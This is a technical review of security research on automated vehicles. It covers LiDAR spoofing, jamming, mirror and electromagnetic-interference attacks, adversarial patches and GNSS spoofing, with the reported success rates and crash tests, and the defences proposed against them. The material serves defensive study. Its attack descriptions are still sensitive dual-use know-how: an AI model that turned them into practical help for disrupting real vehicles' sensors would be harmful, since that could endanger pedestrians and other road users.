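# Open research challenges in securing automated driving: resilient sensors, robust fusion and compute limits on defences

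## How an automated vehicle senses and plans, and where attacks enter

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. The SAE J3016 standard grades such vehicles from level 0, with no automation, to level 5, where software drives without human help. The software gets its information about the road mainly from sensors: cameras, radar, a satellite-positioning receiver, motion sensors inside the car and, on many vehicles, LiDAR, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses.

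People outside the car can interfere with every one of these. A beam of light, a radio transmission, a sound or a printed sticker can corrupt a sensor's data, and nobody has to touch the car or break into its computers to do it. Security researchers use the word spoofing for feeding a sensor false signals that it takes for real ones. The literature is already large: Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, selected 121 papers for a survey of sensor attacks on cars, drones and ground robots and of the defences against them. (SoK is short for "systematisation of knowledge", the security field's label for a structured survey, and several surveys carry it.)

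### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

The conventional design is a modular pipeline, a chain of separate programs in which each works on the output of the one before. One example is Autoware, an open-source driving system. In its *Architecture 1.0*, sensing and localisation feed perception, which feeds planning, which feeds control. This rule-based stack is still the default in version 2.0.

When a pedestrian steps onto a crossing about 40 metres ahead, laser pulses from the car's LiDAR bounce off her, and each echo gives the sensor one point in space. These points, along with those from the road, parked cars and walls, make up the point cloud, the set of 3D points that a LiDAR or radar scan produces. Software then removes the points that belong to the ground.

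Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes the next step, detection, in which a neural network (CenterPoint by default) searches the point cloud for objects and gives each candidate a position, a size, a class such as "pedestrian" and a score. The network drops candidates that score below 0.35. It divides the space around the car into cells 0.32 metres wide, which is coarse for a human body, so Autoware offers an optional second network with cells half that size for people and cyclists nearby. A simpler routine runs alongside the network and groups neighbouring points into clusters. It can detect objects that the network has missed, but it cannot classify them.

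If the car also has cameras or radar, the software has to combine their data with the LiDAR's into one estimate of the objects around it. This is sensor fusion, and designers do it at different depths. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, separate early fusion, which merges raw data, from mid fusion, which merges the features that each sensor's network has extracted, and late fusion, which merges finished detections. A typical late-fusion rule appears in the survey by Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*. The software projects the LiDAR's 3D box L into the camera image and treats it as the same object as the camera's box C when

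IoU(Proj(L), C) > τ

where IoU, intersection over union, is the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and τ is a threshold that the designer picks. The choice of depth matters for security. Early and mid fusion mix the sensors before any program has checked them separately, so, as Gupta and Passerone point out, a disturbance in one stream can spread into the shared representation. Late fusion keeps separate results that software can compare, at the price of some of the benefit of joint reasoning.

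Autoware does most of its fusion in the tracker, which accepts up to twelve channels of detections. The tracker matches each new detection of the pedestrian to earlier ones, gives her an ID number and estimates her velocity. It publishes its list of objects ten times a second by default. If one detector briefly misses her, the track continues. A prediction program then estimates her likely path using a vector map, a digital map of lanes and other fixed features.

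According to Autoware's documentation, the planner's crossing module draws an attention area around the crossing, and the car yields if a pedestrian's predicted path enters that area. At a crossing without lights, the car slows, stops once and waits a few seconds before checking again, according to Autoware's tutorial. The control program turns the planned path and speed into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

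All of this depends on localisation, the estimate of the car's own position and heading. Khan and colleagues write that cars often need this estimate to be accurate to a few centimetres. Software usually reaches this accuracy by fusing satellite positions with motion data, and often with LiDAR scans or camera images that it matches against a map. A one-metre error in the car's estimated position also shifts a pedestrian's place on the map by a metre.

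### What each sensor measures

A camera records a flat image. The image has the colour and texture that software needs to read a sign or tell a red light from a green one, but the software has to calculate distance. Darkness, bad weather and obstructions degrade the image, and a strong enough light drives the pixels to their maximum value, which erases the detail.

LiDAR measures depth directly and works in the dark, but heavy rain, fog and snow weaken it, and distant objects return few points. The sensor treats an incoming pulse as an echo of its own, so pulses from another source can add false points to the point cloud or mask real ones.

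Radar sends out radio waves and measures an object's range, angle and speed. It keeps working in weather too bad for cameras and LiDAR, but its resolution is much lower, so it is hard to tell a person from a post by radar alone. An attacker who forges radio echoes can make a false object appear, hide a real one or change an object's apparent speed.

A receiver for a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as GPS, computes its location from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. The signals are faint when they reach the ground, and tall buildings block or reflect them. Counterfeit signals make the receiver compute a false position. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) traces recognition of this weakness back to a 2001 assessment by the Volpe National Transportation Systems Center.

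Inertial sensors, usually packaged as an inertial measurement unit (IMU), measure acceleration and rotation. Software can use these measurements to update the vehicle's last known position in a tunnel, but small errors add up and the estimate drifts. Sound at the right pitch can shake the sensors' tiny moving parts and produce readings of motion that never took place.

Manufacturers combine these sensors in different ways. Gupta and Passerone list 13 cameras, 4 LiDARs and 6 radars for Waymo's sixth-generation driverless system, and 12 cameras, 8 LiDARs and 6 radars for Baidu's RT6. They list 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no LiDAR for Tesla's cars, so a defence that compares LiDAR with cameras would not work on them.

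### Why encryption does not stop a false echo

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, divide a modern sensor into four parts. A transducer turns a physical stimulus such as light or pressure into an electrical signal. Conditioning circuits amplify that signal, filter out noise and convert it into numbers. A communication interface passes the numbers to the computer, and a power supply powers the other three parts. A false signal can enter at the transducer or in the wiring and circuits behind it, before the conversion into numbers.

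The simplest attack uses the kind of signal the sensor is designed to detect, such as a laser pulse into a LiDAR. Xiao and colleagues concentrate on less obvious routes, which they call "out-of-band" because the sensor was never meant to respond to such input. Some of these signals are of the right physical kind but lie outside the design range. For example, a sensor saturates when the input x exceeds a limit, and its output f′(x) then stays at a constant c however much stronger x becomes, so a dazzled camera records plain white. Other signals are of a different physical kind, such as sound that moves a gyroscope. The transducer cannot distinguish any of these signals from genuine input. *Sensor Security* (2022) therefore calls transducers "naive", and adds that the controller behind them accepts their output without checking it.

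Even if a LiDAR encrypts and signs every scan and the car's computer runs only signed software, a false pulse that reaches the light detector still produces a false point, which the sensor encrypts and signs along with all the others. The signature proves that the scan came from this LiDAR, but not that the echo came from a person. In *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019) argue more generally that cryptography has mostly solved secure communication between digital interfaces, but that there is no way to authenticate the measurement itself.

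Satellite positioning is a partial exception, because its signal carries a message that a known sender can sign. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists two authentication schemes for satellite signals, SAS from 2010 and Chimera from 2017. But a receiver calculates its position from when signals arrive, and an attacker can change the arrival time by recording a genuine signal and rebroadcasting it late, without altering the message. Sensors that send out their own pulses allow another defence. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016) describes a physical challenge, in which the sensor varies what it transmits and checks whether the echo varies to match. This requires changes inside the sensor.

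Intrusions into the car's software or network differ from attacks that deceive its sensors. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen give the example of an attacker who switches on a warning light by forging the radio messages from tyre-pressure sensors. The false data arrives as a digital message over a communication link, which cryptography can protect. Much the same applies to an intruder who alters stored data or the weights of a neural network, which Gupta and Passerone class as "privileged access". Zhang and colleagues leave network attacks out of their survey, and researchers studying sensor deception generally assume that the car's computers are running exactly the software their makers intended.

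### Kinds of attack

An injection attack makes the vehicle perceive an object that is not there. The car may then brake hard in front of following traffic, even though the road ahead is clear. A removal attack makes the vehicle miss an object that is there. For example, it can disturb a pedestrian's points in the sensor data enough to push her score below the detector's threshold, which drops her from that detector's list of objects without erasing every trace of her from the data. Khan and colleagues call roughly the same pair "appearing" and "hiding" attacks. Their survey also covers attacks that change an object's class, shift its apparent position, or slow processing so that a correct detection arrives too late.

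Many attacks on cameras use an adversarial patch, a printed or projected pattern computed to make the model that interprets the camera's images fail. The attacker typically starts from a neural network and adjusts the pattern until the network misreads the sign or vehicle that carries it. Zhang and colleagues explain that this is difficult because the attacker fixes the pattern in advance, while the camera's view of it changes in every frame as the car moves. Attackers therefore optimise the pattern over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions at once. Repairing the sensor would not help, because the camera records the patch accurately and the error arises in the model.

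An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. For example, a filter that discards any object appearing for only a single frame will look excellent against false objects that flicker, but an adaptive attacker will keep the false object in place for longer. Testing a defence only against attacks that existed before it is therefore a rather weak test.

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of frames or trials in which an attack has its intended effect. The rate means little unless the reader knows what counted as success. One team may count video frames in which a detector misses a stop sign, while another may count test runs in which the car fails to stop. The first rate can be high while the second is low, because a tracker can keep track of the sign through a few missed frames.

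### What the attacker knows

In a black-box attack, the extreme case of limited knowledge, the attacker knows only what anyone can observe about the vehicle from the roadside. The attacker can watch how the car reacts, or design an adversarial patch against a different model and hope that it also works on the car's.

More often the attacker knows part of the system, such as the make and model of the LiDAR. This is called a grey-box attack. Xiao and colleagues note that most studies of sensor attacks allow for such partial knowledge, since anyone can study an identical device or read its documentation. Khan and colleagues also use the term for an attacker who knows a neural network's design but not its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

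In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. Zhang and colleagues found that many studies make this assumption and that black-box versions of the same attacks are usually weaker. Some studies also assume access that a roadside attacker could not plausibly get. For example, Zhang and colleagues mention a satellite-spoofing attack whose design requires the victim's own LiDAR data, which a remote attacker is unlikely to have. White-box tests are a poor guide to what an outsider could do in the near future, but they are still useful because a defence that withstands a fully informed attacker does not depend on secrecy.

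### Four open problems

Suppose the LiDAR detects a pedestrian and the camera does not. An attacker may be injecting points into the LiDAR data or using a patch to hide the pedestrian from the camera's detector, or it may simply be dark. The software can't tell which from the disagreement alone, but it must still act on one of the readings. Deciding which sensor to trust is the oldest of the four problems, and most systems decide in advance. Autoware's tracker reads a file of preset flags that set, for each channel, whether it may start a new track and whether the tracker should rely on its estimates of size, class and orientation. This is a simple form of sensor confidence, the weight a system gives a sensor's reading. If a channel goes silent, the tracker continues with the others, but if a channel keeps delivering plausible false data, the tracker trusts it as much as it did before the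 attack. The alternative is to estimate confidence while driving, but an attacker can then try to manipulate the estimate.

Opinions differ on how well fusion already protects against attacks. Zhang and colleagues regard it as a serious obstacle to attacks on a single sensor, though they found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system with fusion. Khan and colleagues see the fusion logic itself as a target, and complain that papers recommend fusion without evidence that it stops the attack in question. The two views are compatible, and with so few tests, neither group can say much about how often fusion fails.

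A second difficulty is that few defences seem to be transferable, meaning able to work on sensors, models or attacks they were not designed for. Khan and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the 48 studies in their survey propose either no defence or one suited to a narrow attack. Zhang and colleagues observe that protections built into hardware apply to one type of sensor and that stronger or adaptive attacks can undermine them. A manufacturer that replaces its LiDAR every few years needs to know whether its existing defences will work on the new unit.

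Defences also take computing time, which is limited and shared with the car's other software. At 50 km/h a car covers about 1.4 metres in the tenth of a second between two outputs of Autoware's tracker. A check that cannot keep up leaves the planner with older information about the pedestrian. Autoware's developers already advise against running their clustering routines when processing time is critical, or suggest a narrower detection range, because processing time grows with the number of points and images. Redundancy adds to the load. An ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models given the same input, can need several times as much computation as a single model.

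The last problem is how the rest of the vehicle responds to corrupted input. A missed detection in one frame may vanish in the tracker or may end in a collision, and testing the detector alone cannot show which will happen. *SoK* (2022), a survey of AI security in automated driving, calls the lack of system-level evaluation an especially critical gap, because attacks and defences tested without it may have no effect on how a vehicle behaves. A closed-loop test addresses this by letting perception control the vehicle and measuring how the vehicle moves. Even a planner that receives a timely warning needs a safe response. The usual fallback is a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as slowing, pulling over or stopping, but an attacker who can trigger one at will can choose where the car stops. Learned planning adds another difficulty. Autoware's *Architecture design* describes AI planning as an addition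 beside the rule-based stack, and end-to-end driving models, in which one learned model turns sensor data into a planned path, may have no separate list of objects for a defence to inspect.

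## A roadside laser against LiDAR: how far sensor hardware can defend itself

### Why a stray pulse passes for an echo

A LiDAR calculates the distance d to an object from the time t that a laser pulse takes to reach it and come back:

d = ct/2

where c is the speed of light. An echo from a pedestrian 20 metres away arrives about 133 nanoseconds after the pulse left. Each nanosecond of error moves her by 15 centimetres.

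After each shot, the receiver stays open long enough to catch an echo from the far end of the sensor's range. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues explain in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) that a basic design accepts any light of a suitable wavelength that arrives in this window as an echo. If several pulses arrive, the processor usually keeps the strongest. A real echo is faint because clothing and paintwork scatter the light in all directions, while an attacker's beam shines straight into the sensor. The false pulse therefore tends to replace the real one. The LiDAR's own scan sets the direction of the point, so the false pulse can only move the point nearer or farther along the same line.

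An attacker who can predict each LiDAR shot can choose how far every point moves. In an injection attack, the attacker moves enough points to form the outline of a car that is not there. In a removal attack, the attacker moves a pedestrian's points so close to the sensor that the sensor discards them as unreliable.

Another kind of removal attack, called high-frequency removal or jamming, needs no prediction. The attacker floods the receiver with pulses, so each of the pedestrian's points lands at a random distance or disappears. This leaves scattered noise in which a detector finds no person.

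### Random timing and pulse fingerprinting

Researchers first tested LiDAR spoofing attacks almost entirely on one sensor, Velodyne's VLP-16 from 2016. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024) studied nine sensors, including six from a newer generation. All six had at least one of two protections that the VLP-16 lacks.

The more common protection is random timing. The LiDAR slightly varies the timing of each shot, so an attacker cannot predict the next one, and a false pulse meant to place a bumper at ten metres places it at the wrong distance. Sato and colleagues measured the largest possible error on five sensors with this feature and found that it ranged from about 5 metres on the least random sensor to 191 metres on the most random.

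They then simulated a false car up to 14 metres ahead, and counted the attack as successful if a detector reported any object overlapping the intended position. Without random timing, five detectors trained on KITTI, a public driving data set, reported the false car in 80% to 100% of cases. With random timing, the average fell to between 16% and 34%. However, the results depended heavily on the training data. A version of the PointPillars detector trained on a different data set, nuScenes, reported a car every time despite the random timing. It could recognise a car from as few as ten points, which also made real cars harder to hide from it.

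Random timing does much less against a flood of false pulses, because one arrives whenever the LiDAR fires. On the Livox Horizon, which has random timing, the flood removed about 80% of the points in the attacked area, compared with 72% and 78% on two older Velodyne sensors without the feature.

The other protection, pulse fingerprinting, lets a LiDAR check whether a returning signal is its own. The Hesai XT32 sends two pulses for each measurement. It varies the gap between them from one measurement to the next and appears to accept a return only if the gap matches. The flood removed only about 2% of this sensor's points.

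Sato and colleagues fed these measurements into a closed-loop simulation in which a vehicle running Baidu's Apollo driving software approached a parked car at 40 km/h. They started the attack at seven different distances and ran ten trials at each. With the XT32, the vehicle never hit the parked car. With the Robosense Helios, which has random timing but no fingerprinting, it crashed in all ten trials whenever the attack began at least 17 metres away. The unprotected VLP-16 gave almost the same result.

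The crashes are hard to reconcile with the study's summary, which rates random timing as highly effective against removal attacks. That rating is based on tests of detectors alone, in which the attacks' success rate was 35% lower on average on the Helios than on the VLP-16. This reduction was not enough to prevent a collision in the simulation.

Fingerprinting was weak against injection attacks. About a hundred false points still got through by chance, enough for most detectors to report a car. In the team's simulations, fingerprinting at the XT32's level cut the success of these attacks by only 3% on average.

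Manufacturers introduced both features to stop LiDARs on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other. A simple fingerprint is enough for that, since another car's pulses will match the right gap only occasionally. But an attacker can send so many pulses that matches become common.

### The road tests at 60 km/h

A receiver that compares the gaps between pulses has to allow some tolerance, so a dense enough flood will always contain a pair that passes. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) presents an adaptive attack that the same group built to exploit this weakness. The attack requires grey-box knowledge, in this case a rough idea of when the sensor scans each direction.

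In stationary tests, the new attack removed 96% of the XT32's points across an area large enough to hide a pedestrian, and every point in that area on another fingerprinted sensor, the Hesai AT128. The older flooding attack removed at most about 20% on either sensor. Outdoors, with the XT32 placed 12 metres from a parked car, Apollo's detector missed the car 98% of the time over 15 seconds.

The older flooding attack alone removed all the points in the attacked area from a third fingerprinted sensor, the Livox Mid-360. Its fingerprint check seems to have a wider tolerance. A buyer can therefore learn little about how well a sensor is protected from the word "fingerprinting" on its data sheet.

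Earlier physical tests had taken place in laboratories or at no more than about 5 km/h. For the 2025 study, the team built a roadside device that automatically tracks a moving LiDAR. On a closed private road, it followed a car travelling at up to 60 km/h from 110 metres away. A human drove the car, which had a LiDAR on its roof, towards a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane. The team made four runs at each of six speeds and counted an attack as successful when the detector failed to find the pedestrian. They measured the success rate in each ten-metre stretch of the final 70 metres.

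The Livox Horizon, which has no fingerprinting, was tested against the older flood, and the fingerprinted AT128 was tested against the adaptive attack. The table gives the results at 60 km/h. The no-attack columns show how often the detector missed the pedestrian, which is 100% minus the detection rate that Sato and colleagues report.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, attack | Horizon, no attack | AT128, attack | AT128, no attack |
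|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

The study's best-known figure, a success rate of at least 96% until the car is 20 metres from the pedestrian, comes from the Horizon, and the evidence for it is strong. Between 40 and 20 metres, the detector always found the pedestrian when there was no attack and almost never found her during one. Higher speeds did not weaken the attack. The team chose 20 metres because a car travelling at 60 km/h needs about that distance to stop, even with no reaction time. Within 20 metres, the detector found the pedestrian about 15% of the time during the attack, which might let a car slow down but not stop before reaching her.

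The AT128 results are harder to interpret. Beyond 50 metres, the adaptive attack took the detector from always finding the pedestrian to never finding her. At closer range, the detector performed badly even without an attack. Between 20 and 30 metres, it missed her about half the time with or without the attack, so the attack had no measurable effect. Within 10 metres, it missed her less often under attack, which is very unlikely to be an effect of the attack and suggests that the baseline is unreliable. One possible cause is that the detector, developed for Apollo's own data, suits this sensor poorly.

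The study also reports a 100% success rate against the AT128 until the car was 40 metres from the pedestrian. That holds for the runs at 60 km/h, but at 50 km/h the rate between 40 and 50 metres was 81%. Sato and colleagues attribute the decline at short range to their equipment, which sometimes failed to pick up the LiDAR's light, and they expect better engineering to solve this. The stationary test on the XT32 gives some support to that view. The road test shows that the adaptive attack can delay the first detection of a pedestrian, but not that it can keep her hidden until the car is too close to stop.

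The team also tried an injection attack at 60 km/h, against an older Velodyne VLP-32c with a predictable scan. They placed a false wall on the road ahead that contained about 1,000 points on average when the car was 20 to 30 metres away. The attacker has to predict each shot, so random timing would block this attack.

### The crash test

Sato and colleagues ran a closed-loop test to see how such attacks affect a vehicle's motion, using a small development vehicle controlled by Autoware.ai, an earlier generation of the Autoware software.

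To test the removal attack, the researchers put an inflatable dummy the size of an SUV in the vehicle's path. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of the dummy. Under attack, it drove into the dummy at no more than 5 km/h, a limit the researchers set to avoid damage. In the injection test, the vehicle travelled at up to 15 km/h, the most the test road allowed. It stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there as long as the attack continued.

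The test is valuable as a demonstration because earlier studies had not attacked a moving vehicle controlled by driving software. But the vehicle was an easy target. Its only LiDAR, a VLP-32c, had neither random timing nor fingerprinting. The vehicle detected obstacles by clustering alone, with no neural network, camera or radar to check the result.

Sato and colleagues argue that the two sets of experiments together show that a high-speed crash is very likely feasible. This is plausible for a vehicle that relies on an unprotected LiDAR, but the experiments used different sensors and detection software, and a human was driving at 60 km/h. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, a removal attack leads to a collision if LiDAR dominates the sensor fusion and the attack continues with few interruptions while the car is close to the object.

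Adding more LiDARs might help less than expected. Sato and colleagues point out that LiDARs interfere with each other when they scan the same area, so manufacturers tend to give each unit its own part of the scene. An attacker may therefore need to target only one LiDAR to hide a pedestrian. The researchers informed companies that use LiDAR in highly automated cars before publication, and acknowledge that vehicles such as Waymo's may have undisclosed protections.

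### Why a LiDAR cannot simply send more pulses

The most direct way to strengthen a fingerprint is to use more pulses, so that a false signal has to match several gaps between pulses at once. But eye safety limits the laser power that a LiDAR may emit over a given time, so a sensor that sends N pulses per measurement can give each pulse only 1/N of the power.

Weaker pulses mean a shorter range. The light returning from a large object falls with the square of its distance, so if the receiver needs a fixed minimum of light, the maximum range R falls with the square root of the number of pulses:

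R(N) ≈ R(1)/√N

A sensor that reaches 200 metres with one pulse would reach about 141 metres with two and 100 metres with four. Sato and colleagues described this limit in their 2024 study and suggested easing it with codes that fit more randomness into a few pulses, or with wavelengths that the eye tolerates better. Random timing does not shorten the range, because it changes when pulses leave and not how many there are, so they recommended it for all future LiDARs despite its weakness against floods.

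The prototype chip by Nonaka and colleagues, published in October 2026, follows the first suggestion. It keeps to two pulses but varies their relative strength as well as the gap between them. If the chip sent the pair with gap Δt and strength ratio r, it should accept a returning pair with gap Δt′ and ratio r′ only when

|Δt′ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r′ − r| ≤ ε

where τ and ε are the permitted errors. Distance and a dark surface weaken both pulses equally, so the ratio survives the journey. A flood may still contain a pair with the right gap, but that pair is unlikely to have the right ratio too. The idea is related to the physical challenge described in the previous section.

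Measuring a pulse's strength normally requires a converter that runs constantly and uses a lot of power. The prototype switches its converter on only around the pulse's peak, which cuts the converter's power use by 99%. The chip's receiving circuits use 3.1 milliwatts per channel, while the earlier designs the team compared it with use 7.2 to 171 milliwatts.

In an indoor test with a pedestrian target 40 metres away, the flood ruined every measurement when the check was off, but 73% were correct when it was on. This is only a proof of concept, because the team scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the check to the recorded data afterwards. They have not yet shown the chip doing this live with a single pair of pulses. They also tested only the older flood, not the adaptive attack that defeated ordinary fingerprinting, though resisting that attack is the main reason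 for adding the second check. The strength ratio is reliable only while the receiver is not saturated, and a powerful attack beam could saturate it. An attacker who relays the LiDAR's own pulses would reproduce both features, so the team says that such attacks need other defences.

Frequency-modulated LiDAR may avoid much of the problem. It transmits a continuous beam of changing frequency and compares the returning light with a copy of that beam, which makes it less sensitive to unrelated light. Nonaka and colleagues consider it inherently more resistant, but still too complex and expensive for many cars.

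### Recovering the scene from the full waveform

The protections so far try to reject false pulses before the LiDAR calculates a distance. In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) let the jamming reach the sensor and try to recover the real echoes afterwards.

For each direction, a LiDAR records a full waveform, which shows how much light arrived at each moment. It then picks a peak, calculates one distance from it and discards the rest. Under jamming, the chosen peak is usually false, but the discarded data often still contains the weaker real echo. The two standard noise filters that the team tried on the finished point cloud removed some of the false points but could not bring back any object.

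Many LiDARs fire and receive several laser beams at once, and the method uses this to tell real echoes from false pulses. An attacker's beam is wider than the whole sensor, so all the receivers active at that moment record the same pattern of false pulses. The real echoes differ between receivers because each beam may hit something at a different distance.

Yoshida and colleagues tried averaging the simultaneous waveforms and subtracting the average from each, but this left many false peaks and weakened the real ones. Their neural network, PULSAR-Net, instead compares the waveforms across neighbouring directions and over time. It labels each part of a waveform as background, real echo or attack. The software then deletes the parts labelled as attack and takes the strongest remaining peak as the echo.

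Real recordings of jammed waveforms are scarce, so the team trained the network entirely on simulated ones made from public driving data. In simulated tests based on nuScenes, with five simultaneous lasers, the network put 86% of points within half a metre of their true distance, compared with 38% for subtracting the average. Using more than five lasers brought little improvement. With a single laser, the network still placed 68% of points correctly, but the result was almost useless to the PointPillars detector, which has to find cars among those points. Its mean average precision, a standard measure on which 100 is perfect, was only about 1, compared with 63 with five lasers and 70 with no attack.

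For physical tests, the team worked with a manufacturer on a LiDAR that outputs its full waveform and has 96 simultaneous lasers. With the best of three detectors, reconstruction recovered 92% of the vehicles that jamming had erased in stationary scenes. In driving scenes at up to about 30 km/h, it recovered 73%. The team had no recordings of the same drives without an attack, so it is unclear how many of the remaining vehicles the detector would have missed anyway. They also did not examine how often the reconstruction creates false objects while driving, which could make a car brake unnecessarily, and they did not let its output control a vehicle.

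The results also depend on hardware that most cars do not offer. Manufacturers would have to make the full waveform available. At the resolution used in the simulated tests, one sweep covers 57,600 directions with 800 samples each, so the system would handle about 46 million values instead of 57,600 distances. Firing several lasers at once is less of an obstacle, since Yoshida and colleagues list commercial sensors with 8, 16 and 32 simultaneous lasers.

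PULSAR-Net processes about 32 sweeps a second on an RTX 5090, a high-end desktop graphics card, while driving software typically needs 10 to 20. A smaller version reaches 70 sweeps a second and recovers 81% of the points. To save computing time, Yoshida and colleagues propose starting the network only when a separate program detects jamming. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) presents such a detector, which Yoshida and colleagues say has a success rate of at least 90% at cruising speed. The driving software would still need a way to respond to a detected attack.

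An adaptive attacker would try to send different pulses to different receivers in the same LiDAR. Yoshida and colleagues consider this impractical because it would require several extremely thin beams aimed accurately at a moving sensor from far away, but they did not test it. Against this attack, the defence is stronger than a fingerprint that relies on a limited choice of gaps, because the attacker must solve an optical problem, not just send pulses faster.

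### Interference behind the light detector

Pulse checks do little against a false signal that never passes through the light detector. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used electromagnetic interference, one of the out-of-band routes described earlier, to disturb the circuits inside five commercial LiDARs.

Strong interference can swamp the circuit that receives the echoes and affect the sensors that monitor the LiDAR's own condition. In one test, the internal temperature of a VLP-16 was about 40°C, but the reading swung between −200°C and 150°C. Jin and colleagues conclude that the LiDAR's fault-detection software then marked the sensor's points as invalid and dropped them. A fingerprint cannot prevent this, because the discarded echoes are genuine.

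The interference removed points on all five sensors. The VLP-16 and the Robosense RS-16 lost their entire point clouds, while three models with both coded pulses and random timing lost only part of theirs. Jin and colleagues suspect that the interference reached only some of the circuits in those three sensors, so the partial loss does not show that the pulse protections helped.

Two of the five LiDARs, both older models, shut down completely and needed a restart. Automatic shutdown is a safety feature that manufacturers cannot just remove. If a LiDAR's scanning mechanism sticks, its laser could stay on one spot and injure someone's eyes.

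Some interference had only minor effects. In a simulation with random distance errors of up to 10 centimetres, five detectors kept at least 92% of their original precision.

The attack has a much shorter range than a laser. In the team's outdoor tests, it could hide a car from at most 5.5 metres away. In driving tests below 10 km/h, a LiDAR-only detector missed the attacker's car in 87% of 500 frames when the attacker followed the victim, and in 84% of 200 frames when the attack came from the roadside. Both tests used the VLP-16, and the team did not try the attack on a commercial automated vehicle.

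Protection against electromagnetic interference has to come from the electronics. Jin and colleagues recommend shielding, filters and circuits that cancel noise common to two wires, all of which make a LiDAR more complex and expensive. They also suggest stricter industry standards, since commercial LiDARs already go through electromagnetic-compatibility tests before sale.

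## Software checks on LiDAR data: which defences survive a new attack or sensor

Pulse fingerprinting helps a LiDAR reject light from other sources. It does not help when the false point comes from the sensor's own pulse, which can happen with just a roadside mirror. A defence then has to check the finished point cloud for points that could not physically be where they appear.

Researchers have proposed software checks on LiDAR data since at least 2020. Most rely on a simple physical regularity, for example that laser light does not pass through a car. Their record against new attacks and sensors has so far been rather disappointing, even though the physics stays the same whatever equipment an attacker uses.

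### How a mirror makes a phantom

A mirror does not scatter a laser pulse as clothing and paint do, but sends it off in one new direction. If the pulse then hits a real object, part of the scattered light returns to the sensor by way of the mirror. The LiDAR assumes a straight path and records the distance

d = d₁ + d₂

where d₁ is the distance from the LiDAR to the mirror and d₂ the distance from the mirror to the object. If these are 6 and 4 metres, the LiDAR places a point 10 metres away in the direction of the mirror, where nothing stands. Many such points form a copy of the object behind the mirror.

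*Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) tested a mirror attack on a Kia Soul controlled by Autoware.AI. The mirror reflected the side of the approaching car, and the car stopped for its own reflection in every successful trial. With the largest mirror, the CenterPoint detector reported a vehicle with 74% confidence. The smallest mirror produced only an "unknown" object, but the driving software still treated it as an obstacle.

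A mirror can also hide an object. When the team put one in front of a traffic cone, the cone vanished from the point cloud and the software marked the space as free. The car was stationary in this test and drove at only 8 km/h in the others. All the tests used one family of LiDAR in clear, dry weather.

The team could expose the trick with a thermal camera, since the phantom had no heat signature of its own. But this adds a sensor to the car, and the contrast weakens on hot days. They also suggested comparing the LiDAR with ordinary cameras or radar, but this requires a way to decide which sensor to trust.

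### Checks designed for laser injection

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) explains why about 60 false points could make Baidu's Apollo software report a car just ahead, where a real car would produce about 2,000. The attack works because detectors must also recognise distant and half-hidden cars, which have few points. The team took the points of 100 half-hidden cars and 100 distant ones and moved them to a clear spot just in front of the sensor. Three different detectors still reported all 200 cars.

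Their defence, CARLO, uses the fact that a solid car blocks laser beams. It divides the box around each detected car into small cells and calculates

f = (cells that a beam has crossed) / (all cells in the box)

A real car has a low f because beams stop at its surface, while a sparse fake lets most of them through. Calculating f took about 100 milliseconds per car, so CARLO first runs a quicker test that measures how many of the points in the box's direction lie behind it. Only unclear cases go on to the slow test, which reduces the average to 8.5 milliseconds per car.

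Sun and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the detector reported a vehicle at the intended place with a score above its normal threshold. CARLO cut the mean success rate from about 80% to 5.5%. But they assumed an attacker could inject at most 200 points, the limit of their own equipment. The false wall in the 2025 road test described in the previous section had about 1,000 points. A dense enough surface leaves few gaps for beams to cross, so it should pass both of CARLO's tests.

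*Shadow-Catcher* (2020) checks each detected object against its 3D shadow, the empty region that a solid object leaves behind it in the point cloud. It traces rays from the LiDAR past the object to work out where the shadow should be, then examines any points inside it. If the shadow does not look genuine, a second step decides whether the object is fake or an attacker has added points behind a real one. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau and Demetriou, 2022) instead uses unexplained shadows to locate objects that an attack has hidden from the detector.

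Attackers can also forge shadows. *Invisible but Detected*, a 2025 study by Kobayashi and colleagues, used mirror sheets to remove points from the point cloud, leaving an empty patch shaped like an object's shadow. The PointPillars detector reported a nonexistent object in up to 100% of physical trials. A check that treats an empty region as evidence of a solid object is probably weak against this attack.

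Two later defences, 3D-TC2 (2021) and ADoPT (2023), check for consistency over time. A real object appears in scan after scan and moves along a continuous path, while injected points may flicker or jump. ADoPT estimates how individual points move between scans and checks whether a cluster stays together. Such a check fails against a steady false object. A mirror can produce one with no extra work from the attacker, because the reflection follows a real object's movement.

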